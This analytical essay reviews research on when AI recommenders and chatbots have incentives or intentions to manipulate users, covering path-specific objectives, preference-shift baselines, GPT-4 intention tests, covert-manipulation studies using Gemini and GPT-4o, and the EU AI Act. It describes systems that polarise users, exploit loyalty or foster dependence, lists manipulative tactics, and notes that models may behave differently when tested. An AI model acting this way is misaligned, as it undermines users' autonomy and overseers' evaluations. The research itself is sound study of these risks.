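In the paper's smallest example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gets it there late, for a reward of 1. The short path gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it and the agent can't walk through them. The agent can push the person into the river, which gives no reward in itself but clears the path.

If nobody has marked the person's position as delicate, the agent's best policy is to push the person into the river and take the short path for 10 points. If the position is marked as delicate and the objective holds it fixed at "on the path", pushing no longer makes the short path worth anything, so the agent takes the long one for 1 point. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty would also work here, since deducting 11 points for pushing would reduce the value of that plan to −1. But their method is meant for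 cases where nobody knows how to write the penalty.

They also tested an agent that takes a random action one time in ten and so occasionally pushes the person into the river by accident. After that, the objective holds the person's position at "in the river", and the agent takes the short path. Its average reward is 1.43, or 0.9 after subtracting the penalty for barging. The paper counts this flexibility as an advantage because the agent responds to changes in the world without deliberately using the person's position to achieve its goal. But this objective would also give the agent no reason to help the person out of the water.

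The designer has to mark the right variable as delicate. Suppose the diagram also had a node for whether the person is dry, and the designer marked that node instead because people hate getting wet. The value of the short path depends on where the person is standing, not on whether they are dry, so holding dryness fixed would leave the violent plan worth 10, and the agent would push the person.

### The preference and loyalty simulation

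Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on a recommender using a simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). Krueger and colleagues studied when a learning system will improve its results by changing the people it serves. A recommender can do this by changing what its users like or which people use it.

The simulation contains both routes. At each step it draws some users, and more loyal types of user appear more often. The recommender chooses a type of article for each user, who clicks with a probability that depends on their interest in it. A click makes that type of user more loyal, and seeing an article makes users more interested in articles of its type. Krueger and colleagues based the rule about interest on the illusory truth effect, in which people find a fake news story more accurate after they have already seen it.

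Each recommender is a small neural network that learns only to predict the current click, so its training does not reward planning ahead. But the simulation trains a population of these networks and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. A network that happens to make its users more predictable will score well and get copied. In the 2020 experiments, this selection step made both users' interests and the user base change faster. The effect appeared only among networks that predicted clicks with more than 60 per cent accuracy.

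Farquhar and colleagues used 10 types of user and 10 types of article, and repeated each run with 100 random seeds. They marked preferences as delicate and left loyalty unmarked. The selection step scored the networks as though they could not affect the course of the users' preferences.

By the end of training, preferences had drifted less than they did without this protection, and accuracy was about the same. Loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, as the designers intended, since they had not protected it.

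Preferences still drifted, though. They drifted somewhat even when a recommender that learned nothing and had no incentives chose the articles at random. The simulation makes users more interested in whatever they see, and an accurate recommender shows people the same topics repeatedly. An older remedy from Krueger and colleagues moves each network to a different group of users at every step, so that the network cannot benefit from the changes it has caused. In the 2022 runs this reduced drift at first, but it eventually made the networks more accurate, and preferences then drifted further. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the simulated preferences are unstable, so removing the incentive to change them does not make the recommender safe.

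### Exchanging the labels

In the simulation's diagram, recommendations affect later clicks through users' preferences and through their loyalty, which determines who turns up. The path test flags both variables. Under the labels Farquhar and colleagues chose, only the incentive on preferences is a fault. If someone swapped the labels, the recommender trained to leave preferences alone would have a forbidden incentive on loyalty, although neither the recommender nor its users had changed.

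The published runs protect only preferences, but a small invented example shows what training with the other label could do. Half the visits to a news site come from sports fans, who click on 80 articles per 100 visits, and half come from general readers, who click on 40. The site can show one of three front pages, all of which would get the same number of clicks today. A mixed page changes nothing, so tomorrow's clicks are 60 per 100 visits. A page full of sport drives general readers away, so fans make up three quarters of tomorrow's visits and clicks rise to 70. A page of celebrity scandal keeps everyone but gives general readers a taste for scandal, which raises their clicks to 70 tomorrow and the average to 75. The table shows how training would score each page, with the mixed page as the default action.

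| Protected variable | Mixed page | Sport page | Scandal page | Page the system learns to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60 | 70 | 75 | scandal |
| preferences | 60 | 70 | 60 | sport |
| loyalty | 60 | 60 | 75 | scandal |
| both | 60 | 60 | 60 | any of them |

A system that shows the sport page is using its readers' loyalty as a means, which is acceptable if only preferences are delicate and a violation if loyalty is. Showing the scandal page is a violation in the first case and acceptable in the second. Protecting both variables removes the objectionable reasons for choosing a page, but it also removes every reason to consider what happens tomorrow.

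Farquhar and colleagues justify this choice by assuming that it is wrong to try to influence users' preferences but "fine to build loyalty by giving a good service". This is a sensible aim, but it depends on how loyalty is built, and the loyalty variable records only how often each type of user appears. It doesn't distinguish users who keep returning because the recommendations are good from users who can't stop scrolling.

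Krueger and colleagues were more worried about loyalty. They describe a media outlet whose inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. This change in audience improves the recommender's measured performance. They add that if some types of user are easier to predict than others, the recommender has an incentive to drive the others away. In the simulation, each user type's loyalty determines its share of the users drawn, so one type's share can grow only if the combined share of the rest shrinks.

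According to the 2022 paper, the recommender by default encourages predictable users to use the platform and to develop even more predictable tastes, while a system trained with the new objective has no incentive to do either. The method supports this conclusion for tastes but not for the choice of users, because the designers left loyalty unprotected and the path through it is still open.

Loyalty could well be delicate by the paper's definition, because it is hard to say how much of a person's week a website should take up, and a company that deliberately tried to increase loyalty could do harm. The best argument for leaving it unmarked is probably the one in the last row of the table, that a recommender that gains nothing when people come back has less reason to give them anything worth coming back for. The 2022 paper lists this kind of choice among the method's difficulties and describes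 it as a complicated ethical decision.

### What would have happened otherwise

After marking preferences as delicate, the designer must specify the baseline at which to hold them, which is the course they are assumed to take without the system's deliberate influence. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to set this baseline.

A policy baseline is how the preferences would have developed under some trustworthy policy, which in the simulation picked articles at random. A state baseline uses a rule for how preferences tend to change by themselves. In the simulation, each user's favourite type of article became slightly more of a favourite at every step. A fixed baseline is the preferences as they were at the start. All three reduced drift by similar amounts, with the policy baseline marginally ahead.

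The earlier proposal to reward a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the original user uses a fixed baseline. Ordinary training can be described the same way, with whatever the system's own policy does to the user as the "baseline". The incentive disappears only if the baseline does not depend on the action the system is choosing.

The choice of baseline made little difference in that simulation, but it can determine which post the system shows. In the main version of the political-post example, if the baseline is a moderate user, a system trained with the path-specific objective shows the apolitical post, which gets a click rate of 0.5 against 0.3 for the political one. If the baseline is a polarised user, it shows the political post, which gets 0.8 against 0.4 for the apolitical one. The diagram and the label on the user's opinion are the same in both cases.

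The designer may also be unsure whether the user would have become polarised anyway. If q is the probability of that, the apolitical post scores 0.5 − 0.1q and the political post scores 0.3 + 0.5q. The scores are equal when q is one third, so the system shows apolitical posts if the designer sets q at 30 per cent and political posts if the designer sets it at 40 per cent.

This matters because the users of an existing platform have already spent years with a recommender. If the company treats its current system as the trustworthy policy, and that system has been showing political posts, the baseline is a polarised user. A fixed baseline has the same effect if it is recorded after users have been polarised. In either case, the new system can keep showing political posts to people the old one polarised, and its designers can truthfully say that it has no incentive to change anyone's opinion.

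A moderate baseline does not always keep users moderate either. In the by-product version of the example, both moderate and polarised users click more on the political post, so the recommender shows it under every baseline and the user still becomes polarised.

### A random feed as the natural course

One possible baseline is how people's preferences would have developed naturally. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to make this precise. Ideally, they would know how a person's preferences would change if that person could access and take in all the available content. Nobody can collect such data, so they instead defined "natural preference shifts" as the changes that would occur if a recommender showed the person content at random.

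Carroll and colleagues proposed estimating these shifts before a company releases a new recommender. They trained a neural network on records of what past users were offered and what they chose, then used it to predict how people's preferences would develop under other recommenders. The method assumes that the designer knows how preferences lead to choices. The researchers consider this assumption almost unavoidable because preferences never appear in the data.

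They tested it on simulated users, because they could check the predictions against true preferences only in simulation. The data were 10,000 sequences of ten interactions. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, and users gradually adopted preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. They deliberately made users' choices more predictable in some regions of the circle, so that a recommender could get more engagement by moving users there.

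Some of the recommenders maximised only engagement. For others, the researchers added two terms to the objective. One scored the same content by the user's initial preferences, and the other by the preferences the user would have had with a random feed. The researchers trained a short-sighted and a long-sighted version of each type. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated users, for recommenders trained and evaluated with the users' true dynamics.

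| Recommender | Scored by current preferences | Scored by initial preferences | Scored by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| short-sighted, engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| long-sighted, engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| short-sighted, with added terms | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| long-sighted, with added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-sighted recommender that maximised engagement got the most engagement by shifting its users' preferences towards the content it showed them. Judged by their original preferences, that content had slightly negative value. Including the added terms made content much more valuable by users' original and natural preferences and kept their preferences closer to both, but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. The last recommender was trained on the added terms, so it is no surprise that it does best on them. The more useful result is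 that the method still worked when the researchers trained on their predictive network instead of the true simulation. The sum of the three scores was then 15.52 with the added terms and 3.36 without them.

The path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues removes users' actual preferences from the score, so the system gains nothing by changing or preserving them. Carroll and colleagues keep engagement under current preferences in their objective, so it still has a path through those preferences, which the path test flags. Their added terms also give the system an incentive to preserve preferences, since a user who has changed less will choose more of what their earlier self would have liked. Krueger and colleagues had warned against confusing an incentive to preserve preferences with the absence of an incentive to change them. They thought it was often better for a system to have neither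 incentive, because people also change their minds after hearing good arguments. Carroll and colleagues agreed that nobody wants a recommender that tries to keep its users the same, and hoped that combining several imperfect standards would be safer than relying on one.

A random feed also probably doesn't show what people would be like without a recommender, because it is still a feed. In the simulation that Farquhar and colleagues used, the policy baseline was to show random articles, which themselves made preferences drift. Some changes that a recommender had caused therefore counted as part of the users' natural course.

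Even a perfect estimate of life without the system might be a poor standard. Someone whose friends are all joining a conspiracy group may be on a natural course towards polarisation. Their natural baseline is then a polarised user, which favours the political post in the political-post example. If a recommender gave them a reason to reconsider, the added terms would penalise it for departing from that baseline. Carroll and colleagues expect the method to penalise some harmless systems, and describe natural shifts as a conservative list of changes that are probably safe. But the list is only conservative if the natural course is itself fairly safe.

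### People whose preferences change anyway

Two years later, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) considered natural shifts as one of eight answers to the question of whose preferences a system should serve when a person changes. They represent a person by a "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges what the system does. Each cognitive state has its own reward function. They define influence as causing a person's reward function to develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. There is an incentive to influence if every optimal policy influences the person.

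This definition counts side effects, unlike the one based on causal diagrams. In the by-product version of the political-post example, the system has no instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion, but it does have an incentive to influence in the 2024 sense if the user would otherwise have stayed moderate. If the user's friends would have polarised them just as fast, it has neither incentive. The system shows the same posts and the user ends up with the same opinions in both cases, so whether it has an incentive to influence here depends entirely on what would have happened without it.

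In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently values each step of being left alone at 10 and each step of conspiracy theories at −100. If he became a conspiracy theorist, he would value each step of the theories at 100. A system that scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time gets 30 by leaving him alone for three steps. It gets −100, then 100, then 100 by showing him conspiracy theories, for a total of 100, so it converts him. If Bob's preferences are instead held to their natural course, the system leaves him alone.

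The same baseline gives a worse result in an example that Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but he would hate being a poet. Left to himself, he would keep the ambition, so a system that scores everything by his natural preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he gets. The system has no incentive to change what Derek wants, but it makes him unhappy because it ignores how his preferences change once he becomes a poet.

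Protecting a variable can also remove a good incentive. In the paper's example, clickbait brings more engagement at first but leaves users disillusioned with the site. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users who trust the site click on honest headlines at a rate of 0.5 and on clickbait at 0.7, while users who have lost that trust click on anything at 0.2. Over two days, an ordinary system does best by showing an honest headline first and clickbait on the last day, for a total of 1.2. Clickbait on both days would bring only 0.9. But if the designer marks trust as delicate and holds it at its natural level in the system's calculations, the system calculates a total of 1.4 for two days of clickbait, so it shows clickbait on both days. It no longer has the ordinary system's incentive to preserve users' trust on the first day. In the paper's version, too, a system that plans far enough ahead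 holds back the clickbait until the final step, while one that scores content by natural preferences shows it throughout.

The remaining proposals also have problems. Scoring outcomes by the person's final preferences gives the system even more reason to shape them. Scoring by initial preferences can lock someone into views they would have outgrown. A system that ignores the future will still use clickbait if it works today. Forbidding any departure from the natural course would prevent the system from doing anything in most of the paper's examples.

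Carroll and colleagues also doubt that any general rule could get all such cases right. They keep every number from Bob's case but change the story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but once energised, she is glad of the nudges and wants them to continue. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and might want it to nudge Diana, although one could call the nudge paternalistic. A rule based only on the numbers has to treat the two cases alike, and under the natural baseline the system would not nudge Diana.

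Carroll and colleagues' own proposal allows influence if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher would all consider Taylor worse off staying stuck, so a system may encourage either career. For Bob and Diana, the versions disagree, so only inaction is allowed. The rule avoids choosing between a person's present and future selves, but it still needs a baseline. Inaction is hard to define for a recommender because a feed has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treated showing ordinary news as inaction because a site that ranks posts by upvotes would probably show it by default, a choice they call "somewhat arbitrary".

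## Chatbots, for which no diagram is given

The programmer of a simulated recommender must choose which variables represent the user before the simulation can run. A chatbot conversation provides only text, so the user's trust, mood or loneliness is a variable only if someone decides to treat it as one. Evaluators make that decision when they choose what to change in the conversation and what to measure afterwards.

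A modeller can still draw a diagram for a chatbot. Ward and colleagues drew one for a single exchange with a language model. It contains a prompt, the message the model sends after seeing it, the person's reply, and a utility that depends on the reply. The path test flags the reply because the reply is the goal. The diagram has no node for what the person believes or feels. If a modeller added one between the message and the reply, the path test would flag it too.

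### Fixing an outcome in words

Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural test for intention alongside their formal definition. An observer fixes an outcome at the value the system's behaviour would have produced, and checks whether the system now behaves differently. If it does, the system intended that outcome. As in the formal definition, several outcomes can count together if no smaller set of them would pass the test. The observer does not need to know the system's goal or examine how it represents the world.

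The test and the definition agree under strict conditions. The system has to respond optimally to every change in its environment, and it may keep its original policy over an alternative only when the original earns strictly more.

Ward and colleagues first apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, one agent always found the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters placed the coin directly in front of this agent, it ignored the coin and ran to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, went to the coin wherever it was, so it had intended to get the coin.

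The experimenters could move the coin without changing the rest of the game. In a conversation, the evaluator fixes an outcome by adding a sentence to the prompt that is meant to guarantee it. That sentence also gives the model new information, and the model may be responding to that information rather than to the fixed outcome.

### Three trials with GPT-4

The trials used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and has since replaced several times. Ward and colleagues presented the trials as demonstrations and assumed that the model had changed its behaviour whenever the meaning of its reply changed.

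In one trial, a user who feared they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin for anyone not allergic to it. The researchers took the change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek medical help.

The added sentence fixes only whether the ambulance comes. To conclude anything about the user's decision, the evaluator has to assume that GPT-4 expected an ambulance to come because the user had called one. That assumption is sensible, but it comes from the evaluator's own understanding of the situation.

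One could also describe the ambulance as a fact about the patient's circumstances. If the user had mentioned an aspirin allergy, the advice would presumably have changed too, but nobody would conclude that GPT-4 had intended the allergy. The formal test excludes such cases because it fixes outcomes only at values that the system's own behaviour would have produced. An ambulance that is already coming is harder to classify. It may be the result GPT-4 was aiming for, or it may just mean that aspirin can no longer delay proper treatment. Under the second description, the advice changed because the circumstances did, which is not evidence of an intention.

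In the next trial, Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already suggested a banana, GPT-4 agreed and stopped hinting, so it had intended the user to say the word. When the user suggested an apple, GPT-4 called that a good choice and then hinted at a banana again. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 had not intended the user to say "apple".

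The conclusion about the apple depends on how specifically the evaluator describes the reply. Praising an apple was new, so the meaning of the reply changed. The reply counts as the same behaviour only if the evaluator asks whether GPT-4 was still trying to elicit the word "banana".

The user's side of the conversation can also be described in several ways. A user who suggests a banana has said the word, is thinking of the fruit and will probably eat one. A user who wrote that they couldn't stand bananas would have said the word without wanting the fruit. GPT-4's goal was to get the user to say the word if it stopped hinting at that point, and probably to influence what they ate for breakfast if it continued. The researchers already knew the goal because they had written it, but a commercial chatbot may have learned goals that nobody wrote down.

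In a variation on the game, the researchers tested GPT-4 for intermediate goals. They told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it needed the user to say "monkey" first, and after the user said it, GPT-4 moved on to "banana". This step is easy to test because the word appears in the transcript. If a chatbot had to gain a user's trust before selling them something, the evaluator would first have to decide what in the transcript counted as trust.

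The last trial produced a result that Ward and colleagues themselves call naive. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text containing dangerous instructions, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to do what the text described, GPT-4 refused. Fixing the user's knowledge changed its behaviour, so the test, applied literally, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user something dangerous.

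Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence stated their purpose. In that case, like Louis, who did not know that the pedestrian he ran over was his uncle, it did not intend to teach the user anything dangerous. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have understood the text all along, and the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, it may have intended to instruct the user.

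Both explanations attribute the refusal to the mention of the dangerous subject. One control would be a prompt that names the subject without claiming that the user already knows about it. If GPT-4 also refused that request, the user's knowledge would not explain the change, and the evaluator would have to redescribe the variable as "whether the prompt names the danger". The control would not show which explanation was right, because the explanations differ over what GPT-4 had recognised in the original request.

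A test for manipulation could easily go wrong in the same way. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a companion chatbot intends to make a lonely user dependent on it. The evaluator adds a sentence in which the user says they already rely on the chatbot for everything. A cautious chatbot would probably express concern and suggest calling a friend. A naive evaluator would conclude from this change in behaviour that the chatbot had intended the dependence.

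### Counting manipulative replies

Other evaluators look at how a system influences people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper, defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons that the person can examine. The paper holds that manipulation always does some harm as a process, because it disrespects the person's reasoning, and does further harm as an outcome if it changes what the person believes or does in a way that is bad for them.

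The study consisted of nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. They rated their view from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and rated it again. Then they could act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, as participants learned afterwards.

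About a third of the participants read a set of cards. The rest exchanged at least five messages with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one side. In roughly half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In the others, they gave it the goal without any tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

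A second language model then searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

It found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when the model had only the goal.

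More cues did not reliably mean more influence. On public policy, both versions of the model changed people's views more often than the cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly. Both also did better than the cards at changing investment decisions, where explicit instructions to manipulate gave an advantage only in strengthening views people already leaned towards. On supplements, the model with explicit instructions reversed people's preferences more often than the cards did, while the model with only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening them.

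People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned others or made people doubt their surroundings. These correlations are exploratory, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. They do not show that appeals to fear reduce the model's influence, since the model may make them when someone is already resisting.

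The main value judgement here is which cues to list. The researchers chose the eight after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics about which ones most threatened people's ability to deliberate. Appeals to fear were among the most common cues, so a list without them would probably have given lower rates. Yet fear can be a reasonable response to a real danger, and the graphic smoking warnings that Carroll and colleagues discuss rely on fear.

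The list does not include one-sided argument. The cards were themselves one-sided, so the comparison treats selective presentation of the facts as part of the baseline. The list also omits the hidden goal. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defines manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. By that definition, Gemini was trying to manipulate people in every conversation, including those in which the second model found no cues.

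The measure of influence also depends on the cards, because the researchers reported it as a ratio of odds. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people change their minds after talking to a chatbot and 25 out of 100 do after reading cards. The odds are 40 to 60 for the chatbot and 25 to 75 for the cards, so the ratio is 2. If better cards changed 40 minds, the ratio would fall to 1 even though the chatbot had done nothing differently. The researchers suggest that this could partly explain why the model seemed least effective with supplements, where the cards took the form of reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive.

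They call this measure "persuasive efficacy" because it cannot separate manipulation from good arguments. It also counts a move towards the model's goal the same whether that goal was the safe fund or the risky one. To say that the move harmed someone, an evaluator would have to judge which fund suited that person.

### Measuring only belief

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) focuses on the change in belief. 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, on topics such as money, work or loneliness. They rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of five to ten exchanges. Some spoke to an ordinary assistant, and others spoke to one that the researchers had given a hidden aim and manipulative tactics for pursuing it. The aim could be harmful, such as making the user more dependent on the assistant,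 or prosocial, such as supporting the user's wellbeing. In half of the six experimental conditions, the assistant also used a profile of the participant.

The researchers then scored the transcripts with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Eight of the nine resulting scores had almost no correlation with how far people's ratings moved. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a weak correlation of 0.137. How manipulative a conversation sounds may therefore be a poor guide to how far it shifts a person's beliefs.

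Asking language models to predict the change directly worked somewhat better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46, but the predictions were still of little practical use. Ratings moved up or down by about 16 points on average, so always predicting no change would give an average error of about 16 points. The best model's average error was 14 points, and the worst model's was nearly 17.

The statements that users rate determine what the study can detect. People who told the assistant that they were lonely rated the claim that AI can provide emotional or mental health support, while the hidden aim was to increase dependence. A user could start talking to the assistant every evening instead of seeing friends without changing that rating, and the slider would register nothing. It would register a change if another user raised the rating because the conversation had helped, which would be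 a reasonable response to evidence.

Other statements mix facts with values. Participants who asked about their careers rated the claim that overworking can improve life outcomes. A higher rating might mean they had learned something about salaries or had come to care more about money. Here again, belief is hard to tell from preference, because a single slider measures both.

The study also measured beliefs only immediately after the conversation, so it can't show whether the changes lasted. *The Hidden Puppet Master* lists this among its limitations and recommends that later studies also measure behaviour, such as what people are willing to pay.

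A change in rating does not show whether the influence was bad, so the researchers judged this beforehand by labelling each hidden aim harmful or prosocial. Unlike the DeepMind researchers, who count manipulation as harmful in itself, they accept that it may sometimes be right. They also acknowledge that steering someone away from a considered choice may benefit society and still be paternalistic towards that person. In such a case, the label depends on whose good the researcher has in mind.

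### The prohibition in the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited some forms of manipulation since February 2025. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the prohibition applies only if four conditions hold together:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
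2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to those people or others, or is reasonably likely to.

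There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm.

The words "or the effect" mean that a regulator need not prove what a system was aiming for. The European Commission also interprets "purposefully manipulative" to include techniques that no human intended, such as those a system learned because its training data contained many examples of them. This covers a language model that picks up manipulative phrases from the internet, a case that an incentive diagram would miss.

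While the Act was still a draft, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, proposed identifying purposeful manipulation by the incentives, intent and covertness that Carroll and colleagues had described. They warned against relying too heavily on covertness, because people can recognise a guilt trip and still give in to it. The European Commission similarly includes techniques that people notice but cannot resist. The recommender that openly explains why it polarises its users could therefore still fall under the Act.

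Franklin and colleagues also objected that the draft protected behaviour but not preferences. A system could change people's preferences long before the change affected their decisions, which would make the two hard to connect. The final text still refers to behaviour. In the terms of the earlier diagrams, the legislators marked the informed decision, not preferences, as the thing to protect.

The pillow advertisement shows that the fourth condition can decide whether Article 5 applies. In its false version, the system deceives a customer who would not otherwise have bought the pillow. But the expected loss is only 1, so Article 5 probably does not apply, although consumer law might. If the same lie persuaded someone to buy the pillow instead of seeing a doctor about a serious illness, the harm could well be significant. The system has the same incentive to change the customer's belief in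 both cases.

The value judgements in the legal standard are in its adjectives and adverbs, and a regulator or court has to decide what counts as an "informed" decision, an "appreciable" impairment or "significant" harm. Under Recital 29 of the Act, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising that complies with the law, are not in themselves harmful manipulation, so part of the question depends on other laws and on what is already normal in business. The European Commission says the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. A narrow interpretation makes wrongful fines less likely but allows more manipulation to go unpunished.

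### Warnings before harm occurs

Designers can use an incentive diagram to spot a risk before a chatbot exists. Suppose a company plans to train one on people's ratings of its answers. A designer can draw a path from the answer, through the rater's confidence in it, to the rating. The path test flags that confidence, and the company could then have raters check answers against reliable sources. But the test would flag confidence in the same way whether the chatbot went on to gain it by being right or by flattering people.

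Counting cues requires a finished model but can be done before release. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* also reports cue counts from artificial conversations with no human participants. Rates were higher there than with real people, probably because the simulated participants behaved differently. Cues did not reliably go together with influence, although the researchers had hoped they might predict it. A count can therefore help detect a model's use of objectionable methods, but not predict how many people the model will affect.

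Experiments on belief and behaviour measure the effect on people, and they can reveal influence that no diagram or list of cues anticipated. But they cannot ethically cause serious harm. Partly for this reason, the DeepMind researchers looked for effects well below the Act's threshold of "significant harm". *The Hidden Puppet Master* avoided high-stakes topics and warns that its data may underestimate the danger in more serious situations. Experiments limited to a conversation of ten exchanges would also miss dependence that takes months to develop.

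The Act does not require a regulator to wait for injuries, because harm that is "reasonably likely" is enough. But someone then has to extrapolate from mild effects in an experiment to significant harm outside it. Even the mild effects varied in the DeepMind experiments, where results in one domain poorly predicted results in the others, and participants in India usually responded differently from those in the United Kingdom and the United States.

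A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models can now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. This affects the behavioural test of intention as much as the counting of cues, since a model that recognises an artificial prompt may not react as it would to a real user. A diagram of the training set-up does not have this problem.

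## Whether the value judgement has only been moved

A designer can draw a diagram before any training takes place, but has to choose its variables, arrows and labels first. This gives critics a general objection to the definitions:

1. Whether a definition finds an incentive or an intention to change someone's mind depends on the diagram.
2. The facts about the system and its users do not single out one diagram.
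3. The modeller's view of which influence on people is acceptable settles whatever the facts leave open.
4. So nobody can use the definition to find out which influence is manipulative without having decided much of that question beforehand.

The objection matters because Farquhar and colleagues wanted to spare designers "the unenviable task of writing down which user-preferences are desirable". If the objection is right, designers still have to make a judgement of that kind when they draw the causal diagram.

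### How far each premise holds

The first premise is true of the cases so far, but only for some ways of redrawing the diagram. Correctly removing other variables does not change the path test's result for a given node. If nothing a system does affects its users, the test will not flag the system, however the diagram divides the user into variables. A critic therefore has to show that a reasonable redrawing reverses the result in dispute.

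The second premise treats variables and arrows alike, but it is right only about variables. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) examines a related problem, how to say that one event caused another. Halpern and Hitchcock hold that the choice of variables is partly subjective, because "Nature does not provide a uniquely correct set of variables." After a serious car accident, a traffic engineer might blame the road design, an educator the driver's training, a sociologist the pub near the highway, and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up. Each answer is reasonable, and each goes with a different set of variables. But they hold that once someone has chosen the variables, it is an objective matter which equations, and so which arrows, are correct, because the equations describe what would happen under interventions.

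The objection needs cases in which no fact settles the verdict, which are different from cases in which the fact exists but nobody can find it out. Sales data cannot show whether the pillow advertisement raised the user's belief or their desire for a cure, but there may well be a fact about which it raised. When one modeller ends the diagram at a painless neck and another continues it to good sleep, however, both diagrams can be correct while giving different verdicts on preference, and there is no undiscovered fact that would decide between them.

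The third premise is weak as a claim about variables. The psychologist who mentions the break-up is making no moral claim. Modellers often choose variables because of the data they have, their training, or a wish to keep the diagram small. If such a choice changes the verdict, the verdict is arbitrary to that extent. This is a serious fault, but it is different from the circularity alleged in the objection.

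The third premise is much stronger when applied to the label "delicate", because calling a variable easy to harm requires some idea of which outcomes are bad.

Even there, the conclusion is less damaging than it sounds, because a factual question remains after the value judgement is made. Halpern and Hitchcock describe how the law might treat a seat belt that breaks in a fatal crash. If the belt fell short of the legal standard for strength, a court could judge it a cause of the death. If it met the standard but broke under extreme force, the court would blame the circumstances of the accident. Legislators make a value judgement when they set the standard, but engineers still have to find out whether the belt met it. Similarly, when a designer marks readers' loyalty as off limits, that does not show whether a news site would gain by exploiting it. In the example of the three front pages,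 it took a calculation to show that the sport page gained this way and the scandal page did not.

### A judgement that nobody can see

Critics can accept all this and still object that the value judgement has only been moved. Carroll and colleagues expect any line between harmful and harmless changes in people's beliefs and preferences to be politically fraught. They say the value judgement is "hidden behind some of the design choices" in methods that compare users with how they would have changed without the system. This criticism also applies to one of Carroll's earlier methods. Users might have moved to the left or the right without the system, and someone has to decide whether that movement is a proper standard. Someone also has to decide what "without the system" means. The options Carroll and colleagues mention are a random feed, a feed in reverse chronological order, a competitor's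 recommender and no platform.

Suppose two engineers with opposite politics agree that political beliefs are delicate, but choose different baselines. One chooses a chronological feed, which would move a typical user to the left, and the other chooses a random feed, which would leave the user's views unchanged. A system trained with the first baseline scores posts by what a left-leaning user would click, so it shows more left-leaning articles than a system trained with the second. The company can truthfully say that neither system has an incentive to influence political beliefs. Neither engineer had to state that one political view was better, and perhaps neither noticed that the baseline favoured one.

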